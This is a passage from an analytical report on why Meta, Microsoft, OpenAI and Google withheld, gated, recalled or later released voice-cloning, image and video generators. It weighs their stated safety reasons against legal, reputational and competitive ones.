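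Publication also helped people working on defences. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), a paper on making a cloning model unlearn a particular speaker's voice, uses Voicebox's published equations as its technical background.

### Audiobox, a stronger model with a public demo

Meta announced a successor, Audiobox, on 30 November 2023 and opened a public demo on 11 December. The model could generate sound effects as well as speech. A user could describe a voice in words, or supply a recording and make the same voice sound sad, or as if it were in a cathedral. Vyas, Shi and colleagues (2023) say in *Audiobox* that they relied heavily on Voicebox's architecture and training objective. They report a voice similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.66 or 0.68 for Voicebox, depending on the measure.

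Less than six months after withholding Voicebox, Meta let the public try a better voice cloner. The difference was that Meta ran the demo itself and could attach controls to it. *Audiobox* (2023) describes two. The first was an inaudible watermark on everything the model produced, which Meta said had survived a broad range of attempts to remove it. The second required anyone adding a voice to read aloud a prompt that changed at short intervals, so that an old recording of someone else would not work. This check was harder to cheat than OpenAI's later one, which uses a fixed sentence, but it also prevented people from cloning the voice of a willing friend or client.

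Meta offered the full model only to a few researchers and institutions with a record in speech research, under a research-only licence. It invited applications from those who wanted to study the model's safety.

Meta later closed the demo. A note on its announcement says the demo was no longer available as of February 2026 but gives no reason. The Voicebox weights apparently stayed private, since plaintiffs suing Meta in May 2026 still described the company as withholding them.

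### Why Illinois and Texas were excluded

A disclaimer quoted in VentureBeat's *Meta unveils Audiobox, an AI that clones voices and generates ambient sounds* barred commercial use of the Audiobox demo and excluded residents of Illinois and Texas. Both states regulate the collection of voiceprints, measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker, and this probably explains the exclusion. It had little to do with misuse, since people in those states are no more likely than people elsewhere in the country to commit voice fraud.

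The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company, before collecting a voiceprint, to tell the person in writing why it is collecting it and how long it will keep it, and to get a written release. Individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. If 10,000 Illinois residents had tried the demo and a court had found one negligent violation for each, Meta would have owed $10 million. The Texas law also covers voiceprints. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026) names Washington as a third state with a separate biometric privacy law, but the disclaimer did not mention it.

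Meta knew how expensive these laws could be. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), filed for seven Illinois broadcasters, podcasters and audiobook narrators, lists its earlier settlements: $650 million over face recognition on Facebook and $68.5 million over Instagram, both under the Illinois act, and $1.4 billion to Texas in 2024. Meta had also removed some face filters in the same two states. NBC Chicago quotes the company as saying it did so "to prevent meritless and distracting litigation".

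The demo's protection against impersonation may have increased this legal risk. Software would normally compare measurements of the prompt reading and the voice sample to check that they came from the same person, and a court might regard those measurements as voiceprints. Judges may read that term broadly, as a related case shows. In *Delgado v. Meta*, a user accuses the company of collecting voiceprints through Facebook and Messenger. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let part of the case proceed. Meta argued that it had never asked users to submit voice samples under their names, but the court did not accept this as a defence, according to *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a note on the case by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Dinzeo's *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint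 suit over Facebook, Messenger audio* (2026) reports that a judge again refused to end the case in June 2026, because the parties still disagreed over whether Meta's systems could identify people by voice.

This legal problem does not explain why Meta withheld Voicebox. If Meta had published the weights, users would have processed recordings on their own computers, and Meta would have collected nothing. But publishing the weights could carry a different legal risk. The plaintiffs in the 2026 suit allege that Meta trained Voicebox and Audiobox on their voices without consent, and that the models' parameters now contain their voiceprints. If a court accepted that theory, publishing the weights could count as distributing the voiceprints. No court has ruled on this claim, and there is no sign that Meta's lawyers considered this risk in 2023.

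Loevy & Loevy also use Meta's decision to withhold Voicebox against the company. They argue that if Meta could recognise that a model was sensitive and withhold it, it could have taken similar care with the people whose voices it used for training. Withholding a model can therefore create legal trouble, because it shows that the developer knew about a danger.

### A voice model treated more cautiously than a language model

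Meta was releasing other models freely by the standards of large companies. In February 2023 it had offered researchers LLaMA, a group of large language models, under a non-commercial licence. The Stack noted that Meta withheld Voicebox despite chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open-source AI and LLaMA's good reception. In the same month as Voicebox, Meta also published MusicGen, which generates music from a written description. According to Loevy & Loevy, Meta had licensed MusicGen's training music.

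Meta was more careful with Voicebox than with LLaMA, the opposite of what one would expect if it had been worried mainly about catastrophe. A language model like LLaMA can write code, answer scientific questions and form the basis of more general systems, whereas Voicebox is a small model that produces speech. Unlike LLaMA and MusicGen, Voicebox could imitate an identifiable person on request, which suggests that impersonation was the deciding concern.

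The comparison is weaker evidence of how Meta would treat a more powerful language model. Meta's managers may have believed that no system available in 2023 could cause a catastrophe, and so have seen no reason to keep LLaMA from researchers. Voicebox was also a research model with no customers, so by withholding it Meta gave up no existing revenue, only some goodwill among researchers.

### Copied voices in Meta's products

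When it announced Voicebox, Meta suggested that such technology might one day let people speak a foreign language in their own voice. Zuckerberg previewed a dubbing feature in 2024, and Meta launched it free for video creators on Facebook and Instagram on 19 August 2025, two years after announcing Voicebox. The feature translates the speech in a reel (a short video) and produces the translation in an imitation of the speaker's voice, which 9to5Mac's *Facebook and Instagram now offer AI-powered dubbing for video creators* (2025) calls voice cloning. It can also alter the speaker's lip movements to match the new speech.

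Meta's translation feature for Reels first worked between English and Spanish. By October, according to Meta's *Translate, Dub, and Lip Sync Your Reels Between Hindi and English* (2025), it also supported Hindi and Portuguese. Loevy & Loevy allege that Voicebox and related models power the feature, but the plaintiffs have yet to prove this.

Meta's AI translation feature is available to far more people than Audiobox's full model was. Engadget's *Meta's AI voice translation feature rolls out globally* reports that anyone with a public Instagram account and Facebook creators with at least 1,000 followers could use it at launch. Creators can switch the feature on or off and review or remove translations. TechRadar's *Meta's AI translation remakes Reels in your language* adds that dubbed reels are clearly labeled and that viewers can choose the original audio.

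The dubbing feature's strongest protection is its design. Voicebox would have spoken any text an operator typed, but the dubbing feature translates words already spoken in the video. To use it to fake a senator's statement, an impersonator would first need a recording of the senator making that statement, or a fake from another tool. Mistranslation is still possible and could be embarrassing in a copied voice, but the feature is of little use for a fraudulent phone call. Meta could therefore offer voice cloning to millions of people while withholding the general tool it had described in 2023.

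Loevy & Loevy report that in September 2024 Meta also signed contracts with five celebrities, including Judi Dench and John Cena, to use their voices as presets in its AI assistant, reportedly for millions of dollars each. Loevy & Loevy also allege that Meta keeps the dubbing feature out of Illinois and Texas, the two states excluded from the Audiobox demo.

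## Microsoft's voice models: one withheld, one recalled, one sold

Microsoft built VALL-E, which Voicebox later outperformed. It published the method but kept the trained model, much as Meta later did with Voicebox. Its decisions about later models varied. In June 2024 it withheld VALL-E 2, an improved version. In August 2025 it published open weights for another voice cloner, VibeVoice, and within two weeks tried to withdraw most of the release. By April 2026 it was selling voice cloning to approved customers through a model called MAI-Voice-1.

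### How a neural codec language model clones a voice

A neural codec language model such as VALL-E treats speech like text, but sound does not come in units like words. A recording of the quality VALL-E produces contains 24,000 numbers per second, each with 65,536 possible values. A language model cannot easily handle such a long sequence, so Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, compress the recording with a neural codec. A neural codec is a pair of networks: one turns sound into a compact code, and the other turns the code back into sound.

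The codec, EnCodec, divides each second of audio into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight tokens. Each token is the number of an entry in a list of 1,024 patterns. The first token gives a rough version of the frame, and each later token describes the error that remains. The early tokens carry most of what identifies the speaker, and the later ones add fine detail. A three-second voice sample becomes 225 frames of eight tokens each, or 1,800 tokens.

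Two networks then predict the tokens of the new speech. One goes through the frames in order and predicts only the first token of each. The other fills in the remaining seven layers one at a time, but handles all the frames in a layer at once, which saves a great deal of time. If *C* is the grid of new tokens, *S* the grid from the voice sample and *x* the text, the probability of a whole utterance is

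p(C | x, S) = ∏_t p(c_{t,1} | c_{<t,1}, S_1, x) · ∏_{j=2..8} p(c_j | c_{<j}, S, x).

The first product runs over the frames *t*, so each frame's first token depends on the first tokens of all earlier frames. The second runs over the layers *j*, so each layer depends on the coarser layers.

To clone a voice, the operator supplies a sample, its transcript and a new sentence. The program joins the two texts and puts the sample's tokens at the start of the sequence, so the model generates the new sentence as a continuation of the recording, in the same voice and often with the same emotion and room echo. When Wang and colleagues ran the first network without the sample, the similarity score fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

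Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of audiobooks by about 7,000 readers, hundreds of times more speech than earlier systems had used. They warned that people could use it to impersonate someone or fool voice identification. The only specific remedy they mentioned in their paper was building a detector.

### What "human parity" meant for VALL-E 2

VALL-E sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words. It drew each token at random according to the predicted probabilities, and an unlucky draw could spoil the sentence. Drawing only from the most likely tokens was steadier, but could make the model repeat itself endlessly. *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two methods. The model first draws from the likely tokens. If the chosen token appears more than once among the last ten, the model draws again from the full range. It can also predict tokens in groups, which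 shortens the sequence.

Microsoft announced that VALL-E 2 was the first zero-shot system to reach "human parity". Microsoft's project page, *VALL-E Family*, defines this as beating real recordings on word error rate and on listeners' ratings of naturalness and similarity to the speaker. Microsoft limits the claim to two datasets, LibriSpeech and VCTK. LibriSpeech consists of audiobook readings, like the training data, and VCTK has 108 speakers with a wide range of accents. The results below are for the version that predicts one token at a time, with a whole sentence as the voice sample for LibriSpeech and about three seconds of speech for VCTK.

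| Measure | LibriSpeech, real speech | LibriSpeech, VALL-E 2 | VCTK, real speech | VCTK, VALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, one attempt | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Word error rate, best of five attempts | – | 0.7% | – | 0.0% |
| Naturalness compared with real speech, by listeners (−3 to 3) | 0 | +0.03 | 0 | +0.21 |
| Similarity to the speaker, by listeners (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 4.61 | 4.47 | 4.42 |
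| Similarity to the speaker, by software (−1 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

On LibriSpeech the model met the definition, although its leads over the real recordings in accuracy and naturalness were tiny and the listeners judged only 40 test cases. Its lead in similarity was large, but listeners judged similarity by comparing each clip with a voice sample, and the real clip was the same reader speaking a different sentence. VALL-E 2 probably matched the sample's tone and acoustics more closely than the real clip did.

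The claim is weaker for VCTK. VALL-E 2 made three times as many errors as the real speakers on a single attempt, and beat them only when Chen and colleagues picked the best of five. Listeners rated it slightly below the real recordings for similarity, and a version that predicts tokens in pairs only matched them, at 4.47. With ten-second samples, the real recordings scored 4.74 and the two versions scored 3.95 and 4.26. Speaker-verification software also gave the copies clearly lower similarity scores than real speech on both datasets.

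Picking the best of five samples makes the model look more reliable than it is, but a fraudster could also generate several takes and choose the best. Fraud does not require human parity either, since a worried relative on a poor telephone line is less likely to notice flaws than a paid listener. VALL-E 2 was therefore plausibly dangerous even if Microsoft somewhat overstated how human it sounded.

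### The reason Microsoft gave, and the reason others heard

In its ethics statement, Microsoft called VALL-E 2 "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to put the model in a product or expand public access. It warned of the same two misuses as in 2023, impersonation and fooling voice identification. Microsoft said that any real-world use on new speakers should include a protocol to ensure that each speaker approves the use of their voice and a model to detect the synthetic speech.

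Microsoft did not say that it was withholding VALL-E 2 because of these risks. Its statement mentions the lack of release plans and the possible misuse a few sentences apart, and readers connected the two. The Decoder's headline about VALL-E 2 called the technology "so good they're afraid to release it". That may be true, but most research prototypes never become products, so Microsoft would not have needed a safety reason to leave this one unreleased. Part of the statement also reads like standard text, because it invites the public to report abuse of a model they could not access.

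The statement also gives little sign that Microsoft considered voice cloning too dangerous to sell. It lists possible uses in entertainment, translation, chatbots and automated telephone systems, and gives two conditions for deploying such a model responsibly. Microsoft withheld one research model but left itself free to sell the same capability with consent checks.

As with Voicebox, the published paper gave other researchers a good start on building a similar model. Chen and colleagues used an open-source codec and a public collection of audiobooks, and trained their networks on 16 graphics processors. They found that training on 10,000 hours of speech worked almost as well as training on 50,000 when they tested the model on LibriSpeech. Microsoft's decision to withhold the model, like Meta's, mainly affected people who needed a finished one.

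### VibeVoice, released and recalled

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. The model can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation with up to four speakers. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *VibeVoice Technical Report* that the model represents speech as continuous vectors instead of numbered tokens, and needs only 7.5 vectors per second, a tenth of VALL-E's 75 frames. An existing language model, Qwen2.5, processes the script and voice samples, and a small diffusion network turns its output into the next piece of speech.

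VibeVoice clones voices as part of its ordinary operation. The user supplies a recording for each speaker and a script that assigns the lines, and can do so without those people's consent. In tests on long conversations, the larger version, with 7 billion parameters, imitated speakers more closely than a commercial model from ElevenLabs, scoring 0.692 for similarity compared with 0.623. The smaller version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.548. Twenty-four listeners also gave the larger version the highest average ratings, slightly ahead of a Google model.

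Furu Wei, the contact person for the VibeVoice report, had co-written both VALL-E papers, so differences between teams do not easily explain why Microsoft withheld VALL-E but published VibeVoice. Microsoft may have decided that another open voice-cloning model would add little risk, because F5-TTS had already been available for ten months, but it has not given this as a reason.

Microsoft took precautions with VibeVoice. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio* lists audible disclaimers that the speech came from AI, hidden watermarks, and a ban on impersonation, disinformation and real-time deepfakes. Peng and colleagues described the model as intended for research only and advised against commercial or real-world use without further testing. This advice had little legal force because Microsoft had published VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone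 use, alter and redistribute software, even commercially. People who run a model on their own computers can also usually remove a disclaimer from the output.

Ten days after the release, on 4 September, Microsoft deleted the larger model and the whole code repository, according to a notice on PyPI (2025), a public library of Python software. The notice accompanied a backup by someone who had a copy of the code about two days old and had already put the models back online. An update log on GitHub (2025), the site that hosted the original code, also dates a community backup to 4 September. Microsoft restored its repository without the code on 5 September, and the next day the PyPI notice mentioned unofficial software for training the model further.

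Microsoft said it had discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". OpenAI and Meta had withheld their models because of possible harm, whereas Microsoft was reacting to what people had already done, though it never gave details. The phrase could refer to fraud or fake celebrity recordings, but since the stated intent was research, it could also cover a company using VibeVoice to make ordinary advertisements. The recall is good evidence that Microsoft disliked what it saw, but we can infer little from it about how much harm anyone had done.

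### What a recall can do once the weights are public

A recall can stop new users from getting a model from its original source. They may then have to trust a stranger's copy, work out how to run it and do without official corrections, which will put off some casual users. A recall also makes the developer's disapproval public, so anyone who later misuses the model cannot claim the developer's approval. That may matter a lot to a company worried about its reputation.

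But Microsoft could not recall the copies that other people had already downloaded. The MIT licence has no clause for withdrawing permission, so Microsoft also had little legal ground for ordering the backups offline. In August 2026 the larger model was still available from an account that did not belong to Microsoft. Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* describes a copy adapted for the popular Transformers software library, which makes the model easier to use.

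Microsoft also left some of what it still controlled online. In May 2026, the project's GitHub page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), still linked to the smaller model's weights, although the entry for trying the model out read "Disabled". In July the model was still listed in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face, with a download count of about 35,000. Microsoft had removed the larger model, which imitated voices better, and the code that made both versions easy to run, but anyone could combine the smaller model's official weights with a backup copy of the code.

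Microsoft also changed its explanation. In its notice of 5 September, it originally wrote that it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Nobody who has published open weights can be confident of that. The wording was still there in a copy of the page from December 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). By May 2026 the notice, under the same date, said only that Microsoft had removed the text-to-speech code, and no longer suggested a return. The change may also have been a routine update, since Microsoft had by then put other models in the repository and "disabled" no longer described it accurately.

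Microsoft applied what it had learned to one of these models, VibeVoice-Realtime, which it released on 3 December 2025. The model also has open weights, but Microsoft supplied its voices as ready-made numerical files instead of letting users provide recordings, partly "to mitigate deepfake risks" and partly, it said, to make the model respond faster. Users who wanted a custom voice had to contact the team. Microsoft was trying to apply OpenAI's division between preset and custom voices to a model that people could download, so a determined engineer might find a way around it. The model was still popular despite the restriction, with a download count of about 649,000 in July 2026. That was many times the count for the smaller VibeVoice model that could clone voices, though VibeVoice-Realtime's speed and the availability of its code must have helped.

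### MAI-Voice, sold with a consent check

On 2 April 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced that customers could create a custom voice from a few seconds of audio. The model, MAI-Voice-1, can produce a minute of speech in one second. *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry* (Suleyman, 2026) gives a starting price of $22 per million characters. At that price, a 1,000-character telephone message, which takes about a minute to read aloud, costs roughly two cents. This would not deter a fraudster, so the protection has to come from Microsoft's control over who may clone voices.

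According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026), a customer first applies for gated access, through the same review that Microsoft uses for Custom Neural Voice and custom avatars. Once approved, the customer can use Personal Voice, the cloning service, by uploading a recording of the speaker giving consent and a sample of the speaker's voice up to two minutes long. Microsoft then creates a voice profile that can read any text aloud.

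In the model card, Microsoft presents these steps as a way to ensure that customers clone voices lawfully, and cites its responsible AI policies. It also cited its general AI principles in its explanations for VALL-E 2 and VibeVoice. None of the three explanations mentions Microsoft's separate rules for frontier models.

MAI-Voice-2 followed on 2 June and extended cloning from English to 15 languages. Microsoft recommended samples of 5 to 60 seconds and still required customers to apply for access. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) asserts that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible", a much stronger claim than the published procedure supports. A customer who had passed the review could try to submit an artificial consent recording, as with OpenAI's service, and the announcement gives no test results showing that Microsoft would catch it.

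Microsoft also described the speech as "indistinguishable from recordings of the same voice". It published a listening test in which 45.5% of responses favoured MAI-Voice-2, 44% favoured a real human recording and 10.5% were ties. Microsoft ran the test, which covered 11 languages and drew 2,222 responses, and named no outside tester. The model led by about 30 responses, which could easily be chance, so the result suggests that listeners liked the two equally well. It does not show that the two are indistinguishable, because a listener may recognise the artificial voice and still prefer it, perhaps because it is clearer. Barrington and colleagues, by contrast, had asked their listeners whether each clip was real.

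Even with that reservation, by 2026 Microsoft was claiming at least as much for a product as it had for the research model it withheld in 2024, and in many more languages. It had set two conditions for VALL-E 2, a consent protocol and a model to detect the synthetic speech. It had put the consent protocol into practice, but neither the MAI-Voice-1 model card nor the announcement of that model's successor mentions a detection model. A detector would mostly protect people outside the transaction, such as a bank clerk who receives a call, while a consent check also protects Microsoft and its customers from claims by the speaker.

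The three decisions make more sense if Microsoft cared mainly about control over users. It sold cloning where it could approve customers and cut them off, and tried to withdraw it where it could not. The quality of the imitation does not explain the pattern, because Microsoft made its boldest claims about the model it sold. A fear that voice cloning was a step towards some larger disaster would not explain it either, since approved customers get the same capability as anyone else. Commercial interest fits the sale of MAI-Voice, but VibeVoice had been free, so Microsoft gave up little revenue by recalling it.

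In October 2026, Microsoft's *Turn enterprise knowledge into a personalized voice and avatar agent in minutes* advertised a service that answers customers' questions from a company's documents. The service speaks in a voice cloned with Personal Voice and appears as a custom avatar based on a photograph. In 2024, Microsoft had also withheld VASA-1, a research model that makes a photograph of a face appear to talk.

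## Image and video generators that were held back and then released

Two years before Microsoft withheld VASA-1, OpenAI and Google held back programs that generate realistic images from a written description. OpenAI opened its program to everyone within six months. By then, two smaller companies had released rival generators with fewer restrictions, but the timing only partly supports the conclusion that competition led OpenAI to open its program.

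### DALL-E 2 and its waiting list

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. Kahn (2022), in *Move over, Photoshop*, predicted that it would make photorealistic pictures much easier to create and edit. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the first users were 200 artists, researchers and other people the company trusted.

OpenAI had spent months preparing, including removing violent and sexual images from the training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* presents this step as necessary for sharing the model with a broad audience. In February it asked about 25 outside researchers to look for flaws. The Washington Post's *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2022) reports that they worried most about realistic pictures of people, which could be used for harassment and bullying, and advised OpenAI not to let users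 generate or upload realistic faces. Even at its most cautious, OpenAI took more risk than they recommended. It blocked uploads but let users generate faces, because, said its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, it could not otherwise learn how to do so safely. It only told testers not to share realistic faces on social media.

On 18 May OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that users had created over 3 million images. Of the images they had downloaded or shared publicly, less than 0.05% were flagged as possible rule violations. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags, or fewer than 15 per 100,000 downloaded or shared images. This rate is reassuring, but it comes from a small group of early users and leaves out any violations that went unflagged.

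Around 21 June, OpenAI began letting testers share realistic faces of people who did not exist. An email quoted in Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* attributes the change to two new safety measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* explains that OpenAI had feared fake pictures of celebrities and politicians would be used for fraud, but now said it could block attempts to generate such pictures.

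On 20 July 2022 OpenAI started inviting a million people from the waiting list to use DALL·E. It gave them some free credits, charged $15 for 115 more, and allowed them to sell the images they made. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) lists the remaining limits. The system rejected uploads containing realistic faces and requests for public figures, and used other techniques to avoid generating photorealistic faces of real people.

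The Post also reports that OpenAI saw the link between words and images as a possible key to artificial general intelligence, or AI as smart as a human. Yet the restrictions on DALL-E 2 dealt with harassment, deception, bias and offensive pictures, all of which were possible with the existing model.

### Google's Imagen

In May 2022, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al.) described Google's Imagen and announced that Google would release neither the code nor a public demo.

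Imagen builds a picture in stages. A language model trained only on text converts the prompt into numbers. A diffusion model then turns random noise into an image of 64 by 64 pixels that fits those numbers, and two further models enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024. At each step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference. If *z* is the noisy image, *c* the prompt and ε the network's estimate, the program uses

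ε̃ = w·ε(z, c) + (1 − w)·ε(z).

When the weight *w* is 1, this is the estimate with the prompt. Raising the weight, a technique called guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt more closely but can also make the colours unnaturally strong. Saharia and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling pixels that went out of range.

Imagen beat DALL-E 2 on a standard measure of image quality, scoring 7.3 against 10.4, where lower is better. Human raters who compared its images with real photographs judged Imagen's image more realistic about 39% of the time, and 44% when the test left out pictures of people. A rate of 50% would mean they had no preference.

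Google gave misuse, including harassment and misinformation, as one reason for withholding Imagen, but it wrote far more about the training data. Nearly half of the roughly 860 million captioned images came from the public dataset LAION-400M, in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In Google's small tests, Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

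Unlike a voice cloner, which mostly does harm when somebody sets out to deceive, a biased image generator can embarrass its developer when a well-meaning user types "lawyer" and gets a row of white men, as DALL-E 2's outside testers found. Google needed better data or some way to correct Imagen's output, and proof of consent would not help. Saharia and colleagues wrote that developers had to deal with many such problems before putting models like Imagen into products for the public.

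### Stable Diffusion and the end of the waiting list

Midjourney, a small company, opened its image generator to the public in mid-July 2022, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API*. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in late August with open weights, so people could run it for free on their own computers. The project's leader, Emad Mostaque, told the Post that restrictions like OpenAI's were a "paternalistic approach of not trusting users". Within weeks, users had made degrading pictures of the climate activist Greta Thunberg. Mostaque said people who misused the technology should take personal responsibility, and that his company had released software to block unsafe images.

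OpenAI relaxed two more of its limits in September. It first allowed users to upload and edit realistic faces, which it had forbidden in July. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* quotes an email that mentions a reconstructive surgeon who wanted to show patients their likely results, and film-makers who wanted to edit scenes with people in them. About a week later, on 28 September, OpenAI removed the waiting list.

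| 2022 | OpenAI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Announces DALL-E 2 | |
| May | Begins admitting up to 1,000 people a week (18 May) | Google describes Imagen and withholds it |
| About 21 June | Lets testers share realistic faces of invented people | |
| Mid-July | | Midjourney opens to the public |
| 20 July | Begins inviting a million people | |
| Late August | | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion with open weights |
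| September | Allows uploads of realistic faces, then ends the waiting list (28 September) | |
| 3 November | Opens DALL-E to software developers | |

### Did competition end the restraint?

OpenAI had begun to relax its limits well before Stable Diffusion was released. At 1,000 people a week it would have admitted about 9,000 between 18 May and 20 July, and it then invited a million. Neither that jump nor the June decision on faces can have been a reaction to a release in late August. OpenAI may have known that rivals were coming, however, and Midjourney opened only days before the July announcement. (OpenAI's later timeline puts its own expansion in June, but the announcement is dated 20 July.)

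The September changes fit the competitive explanation better. In July OpenAI had listed the ban on uploading faces among its safeguards, and it lifted the ban about a month after a generator with no enforceable rules became available for anyone to download. By then, people who wanted to harass someone could get an image generator elsewhere, so the waiting list mainly kept customers away from OpenAI.

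OpenAI attributed the change to better safeguards. It said it had made its filters more robust and found new ways to detect misuse, but its announcement of 28 September contains no figures that would let outsiders judge the improvement. The system failed to stop the Post's reporter from uploading and editing well-known photographs of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, two of the most recognisable faces in the industry. A filter can improve and still make such mistakes, but they make it harder to believe that better filters alone explain the change.

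Both explanations are probably partly right. OpenAI had started work on safeguards before any of these rivals appeared, and it would have relaxed some restrictions anyway. Competition may have affected how good the safeguards had to be before OpenAI considered them sufficient. OpenAI still kept some limits, such as its ban on pictures of politicians and celebrities, which was in place at the end of September.

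Google faced the same rivals but moved more slowly. In October 2022, the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence image generators bring delight* (2022) still described Google's image generators as under development. So a rival's release was not enough on its own to make a developer follow. One difference is that OpenAI had been selling DALL-E credits since July and could lose paying customers, while Google had no public image generator.

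The Independent reported in September 2023 that large technology companies were building image generators into familiar products, including Google's YouTube. The companies were also trying to persuade businesses and regulators that they had stronger safeguards against copyright theft and troubling content. David Truog, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said businesses had been wary of the earlier generators. Safeguards had therefore become a way to win customers, but the release of Google's products does not show whether the company had solved the training data problems it described in 2022.

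### VASA-1 and a condition nobody can verify

VASA-1, which Microsoft presented in April 2024, makes a single photograph of a face appear to speak. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) first trained a network to separate a face into its three-dimensional appearance, the person's identity, head position and facial movements. To keep head position apart from facial movements, they took two frames from the same video. They gave the second frame the first frame's head position, and the first frame the second's facial movements. If the network had separated position from movement properly, the two resulting pictures would be identical, so the training penalised any difference between them.

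To animate a photograph, the operator supplies a recording of speech. A diffusion model generates head and facial movements to match the speech, and the first network applies them to the face in the photograph. VASA-1 does not clone the voice, but an impersonator could supply audio from a voice cloner. VASA-1 produces up to 40 frames a second on a desktop computer with one high-end graphics card, after a delay of 0.17 seconds. That is fast enough for a live video call, which people may suspect less than a recorded clip.

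Xu and colleagues used the same kind of guidance as Imagen, this time to make the face follow the sound. In one test, it raised the software-measured score for matching lips to speech from 7.1 to 8.0, above the 7.2 for real videos. Overall quality was further from that of real video. On a scale where lower is better, VASA-1 scored 106, compared with 210 for the best of three earlier systems and 29 for real video. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that the videos still had identifiable flaws. They also trained a detector that distinguished VASA-1's output from real video with 97.8% accuracy. If it erred equally often on both kinds, it would wrongly flag about 22,000 of every million real videos.

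Microsoft did not release the model. In a statement that The Stack dates to 15 April, the company said it had no plans to release a demo, a product or further technical details until it was "certain that the technology will be used responsibly and in accordance with proper regulations", according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake tool, declines to release it*. This is more explicit than Microsoft's statement on VALL-E 2.

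Read literally, this condition is impossible to meet, because no developer can be certain how strangers will use a tool. Microsoft also did not say which regulations it considered proper or who would judge. The condition resembles Microsoft's short-lived promise about VibeVoice, whereas an outsider could at least look for evidence that OpenAI's two conditions for voice cloning had been met.

It is unclear whether Microsoft now considers the condition met. It continued the research, and Microsoft Research introduced a follow-on project, *VASA-3D*, in November 2025. Microsoft also offers approved customers a similar capability, avatars based on a photograph, although how people will use them is far from certain.

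Withholding VASA-1 probably also gained less time than the strong wording suggests. Training took about ten days on modest equipment, and one of the two video collections was public. Even when trained on a tenth of the clips, the motion model beat the earlier systems on lip movements and video quality. Xu and colleagues mention two other teams that were getting promising results with a slower method.

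### Consent and likeness in Sora

OpenAI previewed Sora, which generates video from a written description, in February 2024 and opened it to the public at the end of that year. In September 2025 it launched an improved version, Sora 2, with an app for sharing the videos. OpenAI's *Sora 2 system card* names misleading videos and the use of people's likenesses without consent as new risks. At first OpenAI admitted users by invitation. It restricted all video uploads, as well as uploads of photographs showing realistic people, and moderated content involving children more strictly.

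About six months later, OpenAI was ready to accept photographs of people under rules described in *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards on likeness & teens* (Mitchell, 2026). The strongest protection applied to "characters", digital copies that users made of their own face and voice. The owner decided who could use a character, could withdraw permission at any time, and could see, delete or report every video that included it, even other people's unpublished drafts. A stricter setting limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to the person's appearance. OpenAI blocked depictions of public figures unless they had made characters of themselves.

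To make a video from a photograph of family or friends, users had to attest that they had the right to upload it and that the people in it consented. OpenAI relied on their word. It moderated these videos more strictly than those made with characters, and limited them further if the photograph showed someone who looked young.

The attestation rule was much weaker than the consent recording OpenAI requires for Custom Voices, because a dishonest user can attest to anything and the person in the photograph may never find out. One possible reason for the difference is that scammers can use a convincing voice to defraud someone's relative over the telephone, while a short video in an app is easier to label. Another is that requiring a consent recording from everyone in a family snapshot would have made the feature tedious to use.

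OpenAI labelled Sora's videos fairly thoroughly. It attached information about the video's origin to every file, and could trace videos back to Sora with its own image and audio search. Many videos also carried a moving watermark with the creator's name, which was compulsory for shared videos made from photographs of people. These measures help viewers and investigators after somebody has made a fake. They also make it easier to link a harmful video to OpenAI, so the company accepted some risk to its reputation to be able to trace abuse.

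Public figures had the best protection because OpenAI blocked depictions of them by default, while private people depended on the honesty of whoever had their photograph. Software can recognise famous faces more easily than it can establish whether a private person has agreed to appear in a video. The difference also suits a company worried about publicity, since a fake of a president would attract far more of it than a fake of a private person.

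Two other companies imposed limits only after the harm had become public. In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, restricted how its chatbot Grok could edit images of real people. In February the Chinese company ByteDance suspended a feature of its video generator Seedance 2.0 that produced a voice from a photograph. If that voice resembled the person's own, an impersonator would not need even a few seconds of recorded speech. OpenAI, by contrast, had anticipated at least some of these dangers before launching Sora 2.

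### Why OpenAI closed Sora

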